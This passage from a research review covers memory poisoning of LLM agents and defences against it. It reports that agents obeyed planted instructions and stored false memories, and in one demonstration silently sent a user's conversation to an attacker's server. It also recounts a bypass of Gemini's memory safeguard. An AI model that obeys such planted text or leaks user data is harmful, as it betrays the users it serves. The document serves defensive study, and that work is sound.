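One reason may be that planted texts multiply. When an agent obeys a planted text, its record of the session can mention what it did, and the memory system can copy or rewrite the text in new records. With plain texts, in trajectories of one kind of task, 18% to 40% of the retrievals included at least one of these descendants. In 1% to 8% of retrievals, only descendants came back, so deleting the original record would not have stopped them. Extra copies also make it more likely that one will be close to a request, which helps an attacker when the memory is crowded.

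Users might not notice any of this from the quality of the agent's work, because the planted text hardly changed the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed after the chat history. But it made agents with A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 somewhat worse at answering a question about the earlier chats.

### Loading memory or searching it

Letta's core section, like Hermes Agent's main memory, is in every prompt, whereas OpenClaw's agent has to search for its records. Dash and colleagues compared Hermes Agent and OpenClaw's agent in MPBench, a set of 3,240 attack cases, running both on GPT-OSS-120B.

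In each case, the agent read hostile content during a task, and the researchers checked whether the attacker's instruction was stored in memory. If it was, they opened a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent's behaviour reflected the instruction.

| Agent | Instruction written to memory | Later session influenced, once written |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.3% | 17.4% |
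| Hermes Agent | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attacks that worked from start to finish. Across the five kinds of attack that apply to both agents, this share averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 44% for Hermes Agent.

Dash and colleagues attribute most of this gap to two design choices. First, Hermes Agent saves information far more readily. It saved 65% of false statements that read like ordinary facts and contained no instruction, while OpenClaw saved 8%. Second, Hermes Agent needs no search to bring back a bad entry. OpenClaw's agent has to decide to search, the search has to find the entry, and the model then has to act on it. The 17% covers all three steps, so it does not show how often similarity search itself kept a bad record out.

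MPBench imitates real use under controlled conditions. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers put the hostile text directly into the prompt, labeled as external, whereas a real agent would have fetched it with a tool. Both agents used only one model. No case goes beyond a follow-up session on a related subject, so the results don't show how long a planted entry lasts. This gap matters for Hermes Agent, whose small main store has to make room for new entries.

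### Sleeper memories

A planted record can be useful to an attacker even if it influences few requests, because it can lie dormant until a relevant one arrives. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) call this sleeper memory poisoning in *Hidden in Memory*. The attacker controls a document, web page or code repository that the user shares with an assistant, and uses it to try to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. The attacker cannot see the user's memory and plays no part in later conversations.

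The main storage test had 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the false memory was about preferences, beliefs or personal details, and in the other 200 it was about how an agent should carry out its work. The table shows how often each assistant saved the false memory with its own memory tool. The last two columns show how often the model acted on a false memory about its work when that memory was already in the prompt.

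| Model | Saved: preferences and beliefs | Saved: agent's work | Acted on, related task | Acted on, unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% | 11% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% | 6% |

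Storage rates were lower when a separate program selected what to store. That program received the user's request and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the false memory first had to appear in the reply. GPT-5.5's rate for memories about an agent's work fell from 91.5% to 46.5%. On a smaller sample, the average rate across six assistants ranged from 24% when the separate program used Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64% when it used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

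To have the same number of cases for every model, the researchers tested later behaviour separately from storage. They told each model directly to save the false memories, and when a model refused, they used a version that another model had saved. The 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore includes many memories that Claude would not have picked up from a document. (The conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory* calls the range from 60% to 89% a share of successful injections, but the rate covers only memories that were in the prompt.)

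Relevance made the biggest difference. The assistant retrieved the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. A language model, not an embedding search, picked out the relevant memories, so these rates do not carry over directly to a vector store. The genuine memories in the agent tests came from PersistBench, whose cases contain at most 16 memories, so the false one probably competed with few others.

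When the researchers ran storage, retrieval and use as one chain, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations and 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. Success on unrelated requests never exceeded 5%.

These models acted on false memories much more often than the agents in MemoryDojo acted on plain planted texts. The tests differ in how well the memory suited the request, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote each related task around the subject of a particular false memory, whereas MemoryDojo counted every later task. Pulipaka and colleagues also found that false memories work best when they look like useful background, such as a preference or a routine requirement, because the model can follow one and still do what the user asked. In the bookkeeping example, a false note that Harlow Print had changed its bank account would fit this description, since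 the agent would still pay the right invoice, but to the wrong account.

### Attempts, demonstrations and harm in products

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 of their attacks on each of three live assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so these are not general success rates. That selection probably explains why Claude saved nearly all the false memories on the live site after rejecting most of those about agents' work in the main test. The live tests did not measure what the assistants later did with the memories they saved.

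Most of the evidence that people outside research are trying to plant records comes from Microsoft, which reported in February 2026 on what it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Most of the 50 attempts it found used buttons that offered to summarise a web page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a request already filled in, which also told the assistant to remember the company behind the button as a trusted source. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products.

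Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools that promise to help websites appear in AI answers. Further attempts are likely because a marketing department can use these tools without technical skill. Some of the sites also have comments and forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts such a site may also trust what strangers post there.

Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many recommendations changed as a result. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier on an assistant's biased advice, are hypothetical. In several cases, behaviour that people had reported in Microsoft's Copilot no longer occurred when Microsoft tried to reproduce it. The report is good evidence that attempts are widespread but gives little evidence of how often they succeed.

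Microsoft's account describes Copilot's memory as a list of saved facts. It does not mention similarity search or explain how the assistant chooses among the facts. If an assistant puts the whole list into every prompt, as Pulipaka and colleagues say ChatGPT does, the crowding that protected agents in MemoryDojo would not help.

The same is true of the memory in *When AI Remembers Too Much*, an October 2025 demonstration by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 built a travel assistant with the Amazon Bedrock Agents service and played both attacker and victim. When the victim asked the assistant to read a web page, hidden text on the page got into the summary that the service writes at the end of each session. The service adds these summaries to the agent's instructions in later sessions without a similarity search. In a later session, the assistant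 silently sent the user's conversation to a server the attacker controlled.

That is a more serious outcome than a biased recommendation, and the assistant gave no sign of it during the first conversation. But the test involved no real customer, and the set-up was lenient. Unit 42 used the default summary instructions and left Bedrock's optional guardrails off. Amazon, which reviewed the work before publication, replied that its guardrail against prompt attacks is effective. Unit 42 attributes the weakness to how language models handle untrusted text, not to a flaw in Bedrock. Each user had a separate memory, so the attack would have exposed only the person who opened the page. However, developers can have Bedrock keep summaries for up to a year.

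The security researcher Johann Rehberger had earlier planted false memories in a consumer product, Google's Gemini. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how he uploaded a document and asked Gemini to summarize it. Gemini normally avoided using its memory tool while handling untrusted documents, but Rehberger found a way around this that worked if the user continued the conversation. Gemini then saved false facts about him, including that he was 102 years old, and used them when he later asked about his age.

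Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the problem as low. Its reasons may have included that the attack required the user to keep talking. Gemini also showed a notice with a link whenever it saved a memory. Rehberger accepts that such attacks may be rare but argues that the effect on one person could still be significant. Embrace The Red does not explain how Gemini selects saved facts for a conversation, so the demonstration is not evidence about similarity search.

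The OECD's incident monitor lists the demonstration under the title *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025). The entry describes researchers who showed that an attack was possible, although the title could suggest that criminals carried one out. Anyone counting memory poisoning incidents from such lists should check each entry for a victim.

None of these reports describes a bad decision that was traced back to a planted record, so harm remains unproven. The lack of such a case is only weak evidence that no harm occurred, because this kind of harm is hard to trace. A user who gets a slanted recommendation has little reason to suspect a button they clicked a month earlier.

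## Which defences reduce the risk, and where do they stop?

The most effective defences limit what an agent saves, or make it compare several records before it acts. They are weakest when a planted record looks like an ordinary fact, and when planted records outnumber the genuine ones on a subject. Any filter also rejects some true records along with the false ones, so the agent loses some useful memories.

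### Rules on what to save

The simplest defence is to store less. In the MPBench tests, Hermes Agent saved information freely and stored the attacker's content about twice as often as OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend, as a first step, precise limits on what an agent may store.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a narrow rule, because the two products differ in other ways. OpenClaw's advantage was also much larger against some attacks than others. OpenClaw rarely stored false statements of fact, but it stored 68% of one type of planted instruction, compared with 76% for Hermes Agent.

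A narrow rule about what an agent may save blocks true facts along with false ones. If the bookkeeping agent saved only what its owner told it to save, it would keep no record of a genuine letter in which Harlow Print announced that it would now bill in pounds.

Saving only what seems useful does not reliably keep out false memories. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent agents false memories by email and calendar invitation. A-MAC, an existing policy that selects records by their usefulness, let through 84% of them on average. That is not surprising, since a false record of a supplier's bank details looks very useful.

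### Injection detectors

Some detectors scan incoming text for hidden instructions. Dash and colleagues ran four of them on MPBench as supplied, then retrained or adapted three for memory poisoning and ran those again. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that a detector flagged.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Caught, no explicit instruction | Attacks caught after adaptation | False alarms after adaptation |
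|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 42.5% | 61.6% | 2.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 28.3% | 61.0% | 8.7% |
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 18.3% | 47.7% | 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 10.7% | not adapted | not adapted |

PromptArmor, which asks a large language model to look for injected instructions, did best. It caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable patterns, such as commands or repeated claims, but fewer than half of the rest. DataFilter flagged harmless texts more often than attacks. Adaptation helped CommandSans and PIGuard somewhat and made PromptArmor slightly worse, which suggests that a lack of suitable training examples was not the main problem. A planted fact may contain nothing that marks it as an attack.

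Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap. PromptArmor, running on an OpenAI model, caught 85% of their false memories worded as orders, but only 6% of those worded as false facts or polite requests. DataFilter caught none of either kind.

Even a 1% false alarm rate is a nuisance when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 texts, of which 10 are attacks. A filter with PromptArmor's rates would catch about 7 of the attacks and flag about 100 harmless texts. If the software silently discarded everything flagged, the agent would lose about 15 harmless texts for every attack it avoided.

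### Labels of origin

Cosine similarity does not depend on who supplied a piece of information. Dash and colleagues propose labelling each record with its source when it is written to memory and keeping that label, so that the search can demote or quarantine records from untrusted sources.

The software should label each record with its source rather than leave this to the model. A language model cannot reliably tell where each part of a long prompt came from, so it may attribute a stranger's email to the user. Summaries need source labels too. If the agent merges the user's note with an outside email, the new record should carry the label of the less trusted source.

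Rejecting every record from an unknown source would discard many genuine ones. Pathak and Sharma point out that such a policy has a false alarm rate of 1% only if 99% of genuine sources are already on the trusted list. If 20% of an agent's genuine records came from unlisted sources, the policy would reject that 20%.

Labels can do less damage if they only limit how the agent may use a record. In the expense-report example, the agent could take figures for the report from the imported note but could not treat the note as a rule about whom to reimburse. A defence can also lower a record's rank without removing it. RAGRank, one of the defences in the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), adds a source's authority to the retrieval score.

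A memory's source label can be correct and still mislead. Microsoft found buttons that opened a user's assistant with a request already filled in. The software might well have labelled the resulting memory as coming from the user. Similarly, an agent that copies a planted shortcut may save it as its own successful work.

### Counting the queries a record reaches

Once a record is in the store, software can test whether it is a hub. It runs a set of test queries and counts how many would return the record. Pathak and Sharma do this before they admit a new document. For each test query $q_j$, let $\tau_j$ be the similarity of the k-th best document already in the store. A new document $d$ would enter the top k if it scored higher, so its hub score over $M$ test queries is

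$$h(d) = \frac{\text{number of queries with } d \cdot q_j > \tau_j}{M}$$

The earlier example had notes on payments, staff and equipment, and a diary of the office move that lay between them. Suppose the diary is the new document and k = 2. For the query (3, 1, 1), the second-best existing note scores 0.30 and the diary scores 0.87, so the diary would enter the results. It would also enter the results for the other five queries, so its hub score is 1. Another note on payments, with the embedding (1, 0, 0), would enter the results for only two of the six queries, for a hub score of 0.33.

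Pathak and Sharma set the limit so that about 1% of ordinary documents would exceed it, which meant quarantining any document that would enter the top ten for about four or more of their 5,571 test queries. The attacker aimed the planted hubs at a separate set of queries. At the main setting, the gate caught every hub that was aimed at queries in general or reached at least a fifth of the queries on its target topic. When the hubs had to be real text, it caught 91% on average over five runs. With the embedding model E5-large, it caught only 58% of the hubs aimed at a topic.

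The gate also flagged 86% of natural hubs, which nobody had planted. Natural hubs were only 1% of the documents, but a typical one came up about ten times as often as average, so together they filled roughly a tenth of the places in search results. Deleting everything the gate flagged would remove most of those results, including good answers to common questions. Quarantine is safer, because a person can check a document's source and restore it.

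The time the gate takes is a much smaller drawback. It was about 3% of the time needed to add a document, most of which was spent computing the document's embedding.

The alternative is to scan the store from time to time. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner from Cisco that does this. It gives more weight to a record that ranks high in a search or is very close to the query. It also checks whether queries on many unrelated subjects return the same record, and whether small changes to the queries change the result.

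Ordinary statistics can miss an extreme hub because the hub itself inflates the mean and standard deviation. Suppose five records have hit counts of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 100. The mean is 21.6 and the standard deviation is 39.2, so the hub is only 2 standard deviations above the mean. The scanner instead uses the median, which is 2, and the median distance from it, which is 1. When that distance is multiplied by the usual factor of 1.48, the hub scores 66, above the scanner's threshold of 5 for suspicious records.

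Habler and colleagues report that the scanner found 90% of planted hubs when it could flag 0.2% of the records, and all of them at 0.4%. In a store of 10,000 records, that means checking 20 or 40 records. Scanning one topic at a time also found every targeted hub that a scan of the whole store had missed. The operator can then remove or quarantine a flagged record, or lower its rank.

By default, the scanner labels the top 1% of scores as high risk, so even a clean store of 10,000 records would produce about 100 false warnings. A new hub also stays active until the next scan, whereas a gate can stop it from entering the store.

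### Demand becomes visible at retrieval

Hub detection is designed to catch records that are retrieved for many queries and offers little protection against records aimed at a single question. Pathak and Sharma (2026) found in *Coverage Is Not Containment* that filters can miss documents planted in a coordinated way if they check them only on arrival.

When several documents on an unfamiliar subject arrive, they may be an attack or a legitimate upload for a new project. The filter cannot use demand to distinguish the two, because users have not yet asked about the subject. Later searches provide that evidence, since many different questions will usually retrieve genuine documents on a subject people care about.

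Pathak and Sharma compared 300 attacks with 300 legitimate uploads. A detector with access to later searches caught all the attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. The best admission filter they could train caught 4.2% of them at the same false alarm rate. A store can use both a low-compute admission filter against hubs (entries that match many unrelated queries) and a monitor on later searches, because the two detect different attacks.

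Monitoring demand requires a log of recent queries and each record's arrival date. Pathak and Sharma do not consider their detector a finished defence, because attackers may adapt to it. The detector may also suit a company's shared document store better than one person's agent. For example, the bookkeeping agent's owner might ask about a genuine new supplier only once a quarter, which would look much like a lack of demand.

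Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks leave signs in a record's metadata, the information stored alongside its text, but that existing defences examine only the text. Their defence checks both when a record is retrieved.

### Returning nothing, and checking names

A similarity threshold gives a planted record a second obstacle. If $s_k$ is the similarity of the k-th best genuine record and $\tau$ is the threshold, a planted record with similarity $p$ comes back only when

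$$p > \max(s_k, \tau)$$

The threshold matters most when $s_k$ is low, as in A-MEM's nearly empty memory at the start of the MemoryDojo tests. It excludes weak matches but not a planted record that closely matches the request.

A similarity threshold also makes the search miss genuine records whose wording differs from the request, such as the euro note at 0.9. When the search returns nothing, the model must respond sensibly, for example by asking the owner which currency to use instead of guessing.

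Exact keyword checks can remove irrelevant records that similarity search confuses with relevant ones. If a record must mention Harlow Print to appear in a search about Harlow Print, the agent will not see Marsh Stationery's signature rule. But it will also miss a useful note that refers only to "the printers on Mill Road". The check does little against an attacker, because a false record about Harlow Print will normally contain the name.

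Checks on metadata can be more useful. Restricting the search to records from the current user's sessions would prevent one user's planted records from reaching another user, which happened in MINJA, but it would also stop colleagues from benefiting from each other's corrections. Expiry dates could remove outdated records, but a date set too early would delete records that are still true.

### Separate answers and a vote

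An agent normally puts all retrieved records into one prompt, so a single planted record can influence the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. When a passage has no useful information, the model answers "I don't know" and the system leaves that answer out.

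When the possible answers are fixed in advance, a simple majority vote gives a guarantee. If the search returns $k$ records and the attacker plants $k'$ of them, the top $k - k'$ genuine records still appear. Suppose their most common answer has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up has $v_2$. The attacker can add at most $k'$ votes to the runner-up, so the answer cannot change if

$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

Suppose the bookkeeping agent asks which currency a supplier uses, and the search returns five records:

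| Planted records | Votes from the remaining genuine records | Worst possible result | Is "euros" guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | euros 3, pounds 1 | euros 3, pounds 2 | yes |
| 1 | euros 2, pounds 1, no answer 1 | euros 2, pounds 2 | no |
| 2 | euros 3 | euros 3, pounds 2 | yes |
| 2 | euros 2, no answer 1 | euros 2, pounds 2 | no |

The guarantee holds whatever the planted record contains, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. But the guarantee requires several genuine records that agree. An agent often has only one record of a fact, such as its note that Harlow Print bills in euros, so one planted record is enough to tie the vote.

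Free-text answers need another step, because "euros" and "Harlow Print bills in euros" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG can extract keywords from each answer, count each keyword once per answer and keep the common ones. The model then answers again using only those keywords. A second version combines the model's predictions for each next word.

The tests used 2023 models and ten passages from a Google search, one of them planted. The system was guaranteed to answer 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions correctly, depending on the model, and 26% to 38% of questions with short free-text answers. These minimums hold for any single planted passage, and the system did better against actual attacks. On one set of questions, a PoisonedRAG attack reduced an ordinary system's accuracy to 16%, and the attacker's answer appeared 80% of the time. With keyword voting, accuracy was 72%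 and the attacker's answer appeared 15% of the time.

RobustRAG reduced accuracy on short answers by at most 7 percentage points. The loss was larger for short biographies, which have to combine details from several passages. With one model, keyword voting lowered the quality score from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. If all ten passages produce a biography, keyword voting discards any keyword that appears in fewer than four of the biographies, even if the detail is true. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system.

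Letting the model read three passages at a time removed the 7-point loss but weakened the guarantee, because one planted passage could affect the answer from its whole group. The guarantee disappeared when five of the ten passages were planted. PoisonedRAG's original attack filled an average of 4.8 of the five places in one store, so a vote among those five texts would usually have favoured the attacker.

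### Comparing lines of reasoning

When an agent carries out tasks, its choice of action is harder to put to a vote than a short answer. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that has the model write out the reasoning each retrieved record would lead to, then removes records whose reasoning differs too much from the rest. The defence also stores the rejected reasoning as a "lesson", and the agent revises any later plan that resembles it.

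This could catch a record that seems harmless until the agent applies it to a particular request. Wei and colleagues tested the defence against AgentPoison on two agents, one for hospital records and one for general questions. DPR and REALM are two ways of searching the memory. Attack success below means success at the end of the task, and accuracy means accuracy on unattacked requests.

| Agent, model and search | Attack success: before | Attack success: after | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after |
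|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% | 36.2% | 83.0% | 71.3% |
| Hospital, Llama 8B, DPR | 100% | 36.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Hospital, GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% | 12.8% | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| Hospital, Llama 8B, REALM | 100% | 6.4% | 48.9% | 39.2% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 36.0% | 23.3% | 63.0% | 76.7% |
| Questions, Llama 8B, DPR | 48.1% | 42.9% | 51.9% | 66.0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 28.2% | 18.0% | 71.1% | 77.3% |
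| Questions, Llama 8B, REALM | 53.8% | 34.4% | 59.5% | 54.2% |

The reduction of more than 95% claimed in the abstract matches the result at the retrieval stage for the hospital agent, where attack success fell from 100% to about 2%. By the end of the task, the reduction was 64% to 94% for the hospital agent and only 11% to 36% for the question-answering agent. The effect on ordinary accuracy also varied widely, from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 14.

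The success rate of a MINJA-style attack, in which the agent writes the bad records itself, fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama.

Comparing the reasoning in retrieved records works better when the search returns more of them. In one hospital set-up, the attack succeeded 42% of the time when the search returned two records and 4% when it returned eight. Wei and colleagues assume that most records in memory are genuine. In AgentPoison's original tests, planted records often took every place in the search results, which would leave no genuine reasoning to compare them with.

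A-MemGuard works by comparing records, so it cannot check a single record on its own. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning while memories are being formed, tests an adapted version that skips the check in that case but does not treat the record as safe. Torres and colleagues think the method is unsuitable for memories that store facts, because facts do not come with lines of reasoning that can be compared.

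The majority may also be wrong about an unusual case. Suppose an agent handling a bill from Harlow Print retrieves four records, three about other suppliers that bill in pounds and one saying that Harlow Print bills in euros. Only the euro record applies, but a consensus check could discard it and then save the correct reasoning as a mistake to avoid.

Another approach looks for signs of poisoning inside the model as it prepares to answer. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute. It caught about 97% to 99% of poisoned answers, with false alarm rates of roughly 1% to 2%. The detector doesn't change the stored records, so a false alarm loses an answer but doesn't delete a memory. But the operator needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models online usually don't provide. The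 tests used older, small models and known attacks, and the detector may do worse against new attacks.

### AM-Sentry's two screens

Torres and colleagues combine checks at writing and at retrieval in a defence called AM-Sentry. They offer three policies for saving memories. The loosest asks a language model whether a record will be useful. The middle policy has the model give scores from 0 to 1 for usefulness, trust, origin and type, and the software then calculates

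$$U = 0.6 \times \text{usefulness} + 0.4 \times \text{trust}, \qquad V = \text{type} \times (1 - \text{origin})$$

The software saves the record if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$, the measure of danger, is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1, and a plain fact has a type score of 0. An instruction from an untrusted email, with an origin score of 0.2, therefore has a danger of 0.8, and the software rejects it. A false fact from the same email has a danger of 0. If the model rates it as essential but not at all trustworthy, $U$ is 0.6 and the software saves it.

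This weakness probably explains some of the poor results. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the middle policy still let through at least 70% of the false memories that used descriptions or polite requests.

Under the strictest policy, a model assesses each record with a seven-point checklist that includes the source, possible harm and conflicts with existing memories. The policy rejects any record that seems likely to redirect the agent's behaviour, and a second model checks whether the text has manipulated the first. The policy let through an average of 15% of the false memories with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but 77% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so the defence depends heavily on the model that applies it.

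At retrieval, another screen drops records that are irrelevant to the request or contradict trusted information, as well as instructions and unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With this screen and the strictest policy, the average attack success rate was below 12% for each of the three stronger models and 20% for Llama. Without a defence, the agents stored 98% of the false memories, and the average activation rate was about 60%.

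For the stronger models, the retrieval screen seems to have added little to the strictest saving policy. If the 15% that got past the policy had activated at the usual 60%, the final rate would have been about 9% even without the screen. The screen helped more where the saving policy was weak, as with Llama.

AM-Sentry had little effect on most ordinary work. Torres and colleagues tested recall and simple office tasks over a simulated five-day week. For agents using A-MEM, the overlap between their answers and the correct ones usually fell by no more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was larger with Llama because it blocked legitimate memories indiscriminately.

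A week is too short to reveal some likely losses. If Harlow Print sent a genuine email saying it now billed in pounds, the screen might drop the record because it contradicted the owner's trusted note. The agent would then keep paying in euros until the owner corrected it. The attackers also did not know about the defence, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their formulas by intuition. An attacker who tried to get around AM-Sentry might do better than these results suggest.

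### Which measures also reduce honest mistakes?

Checking whether records are relevant and correct can help even when nobody attacks the agent. *MemGuard* (2026), which is separate from A-MemGuard, stores each experience with confidence scores, the results of earlier checks and links to conflicting records, and uses these to decide what to save, retrieve, merge or archive. Agents using it completed more tasks than those using the best competing memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The gain was 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on WebArena, a set of web tasks, and 2.4 to 3.5 points on terminal and software tasks.

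A version that only verified records performed worse, and *MemGuard* attributes most of the difference to keeping the results of the checks and using them later. A lesson that was right when the agent saved it can become outdated, and a check made only when the lesson is saved cannot detect that.

The table separates the defences that should also reduce spurious retrieval from those that only address attackers. Few of the experiments measured spurious retrieval directly, so most of these judgements are based on how each defence works.

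| Measure | Does it reduce spurious retrieval or its effects? |
|---|---|
| Narrow rules on saving | Somewhat, because fewer records compete for each query |
| Injection detectors | No, because an irrelevant record need not contain an instruction |
| Labels of origin | No, unless they also record confidence, conflicts or dates |
| Hub detection | Partly, because it also finds natural hubs |
| Monitoring of demand | No, because it looks for planted groups of documents |
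| Similarity threshold | Yes, when the irrelevant record is a weak match |
| Checks on names and other metadata | Yes, when the record concerns the wrong person, firm or period |
| RobustRAG's separate answers | They limit the effect, because an irrelevant record gets one vote at most |
| A-MemGuard's consensus check | Sometimes, but it may also remove the only record that applies |
| RevPRAG's activation detector | Unlikely, because its training examples came from poisoning attacks |
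| AM-Sentry's saving policies | Somewhat, because they reject records with no clear future use |
| AM-Sentry's retrieval screen | Yes, because it drops records that are irrelevant to the request |
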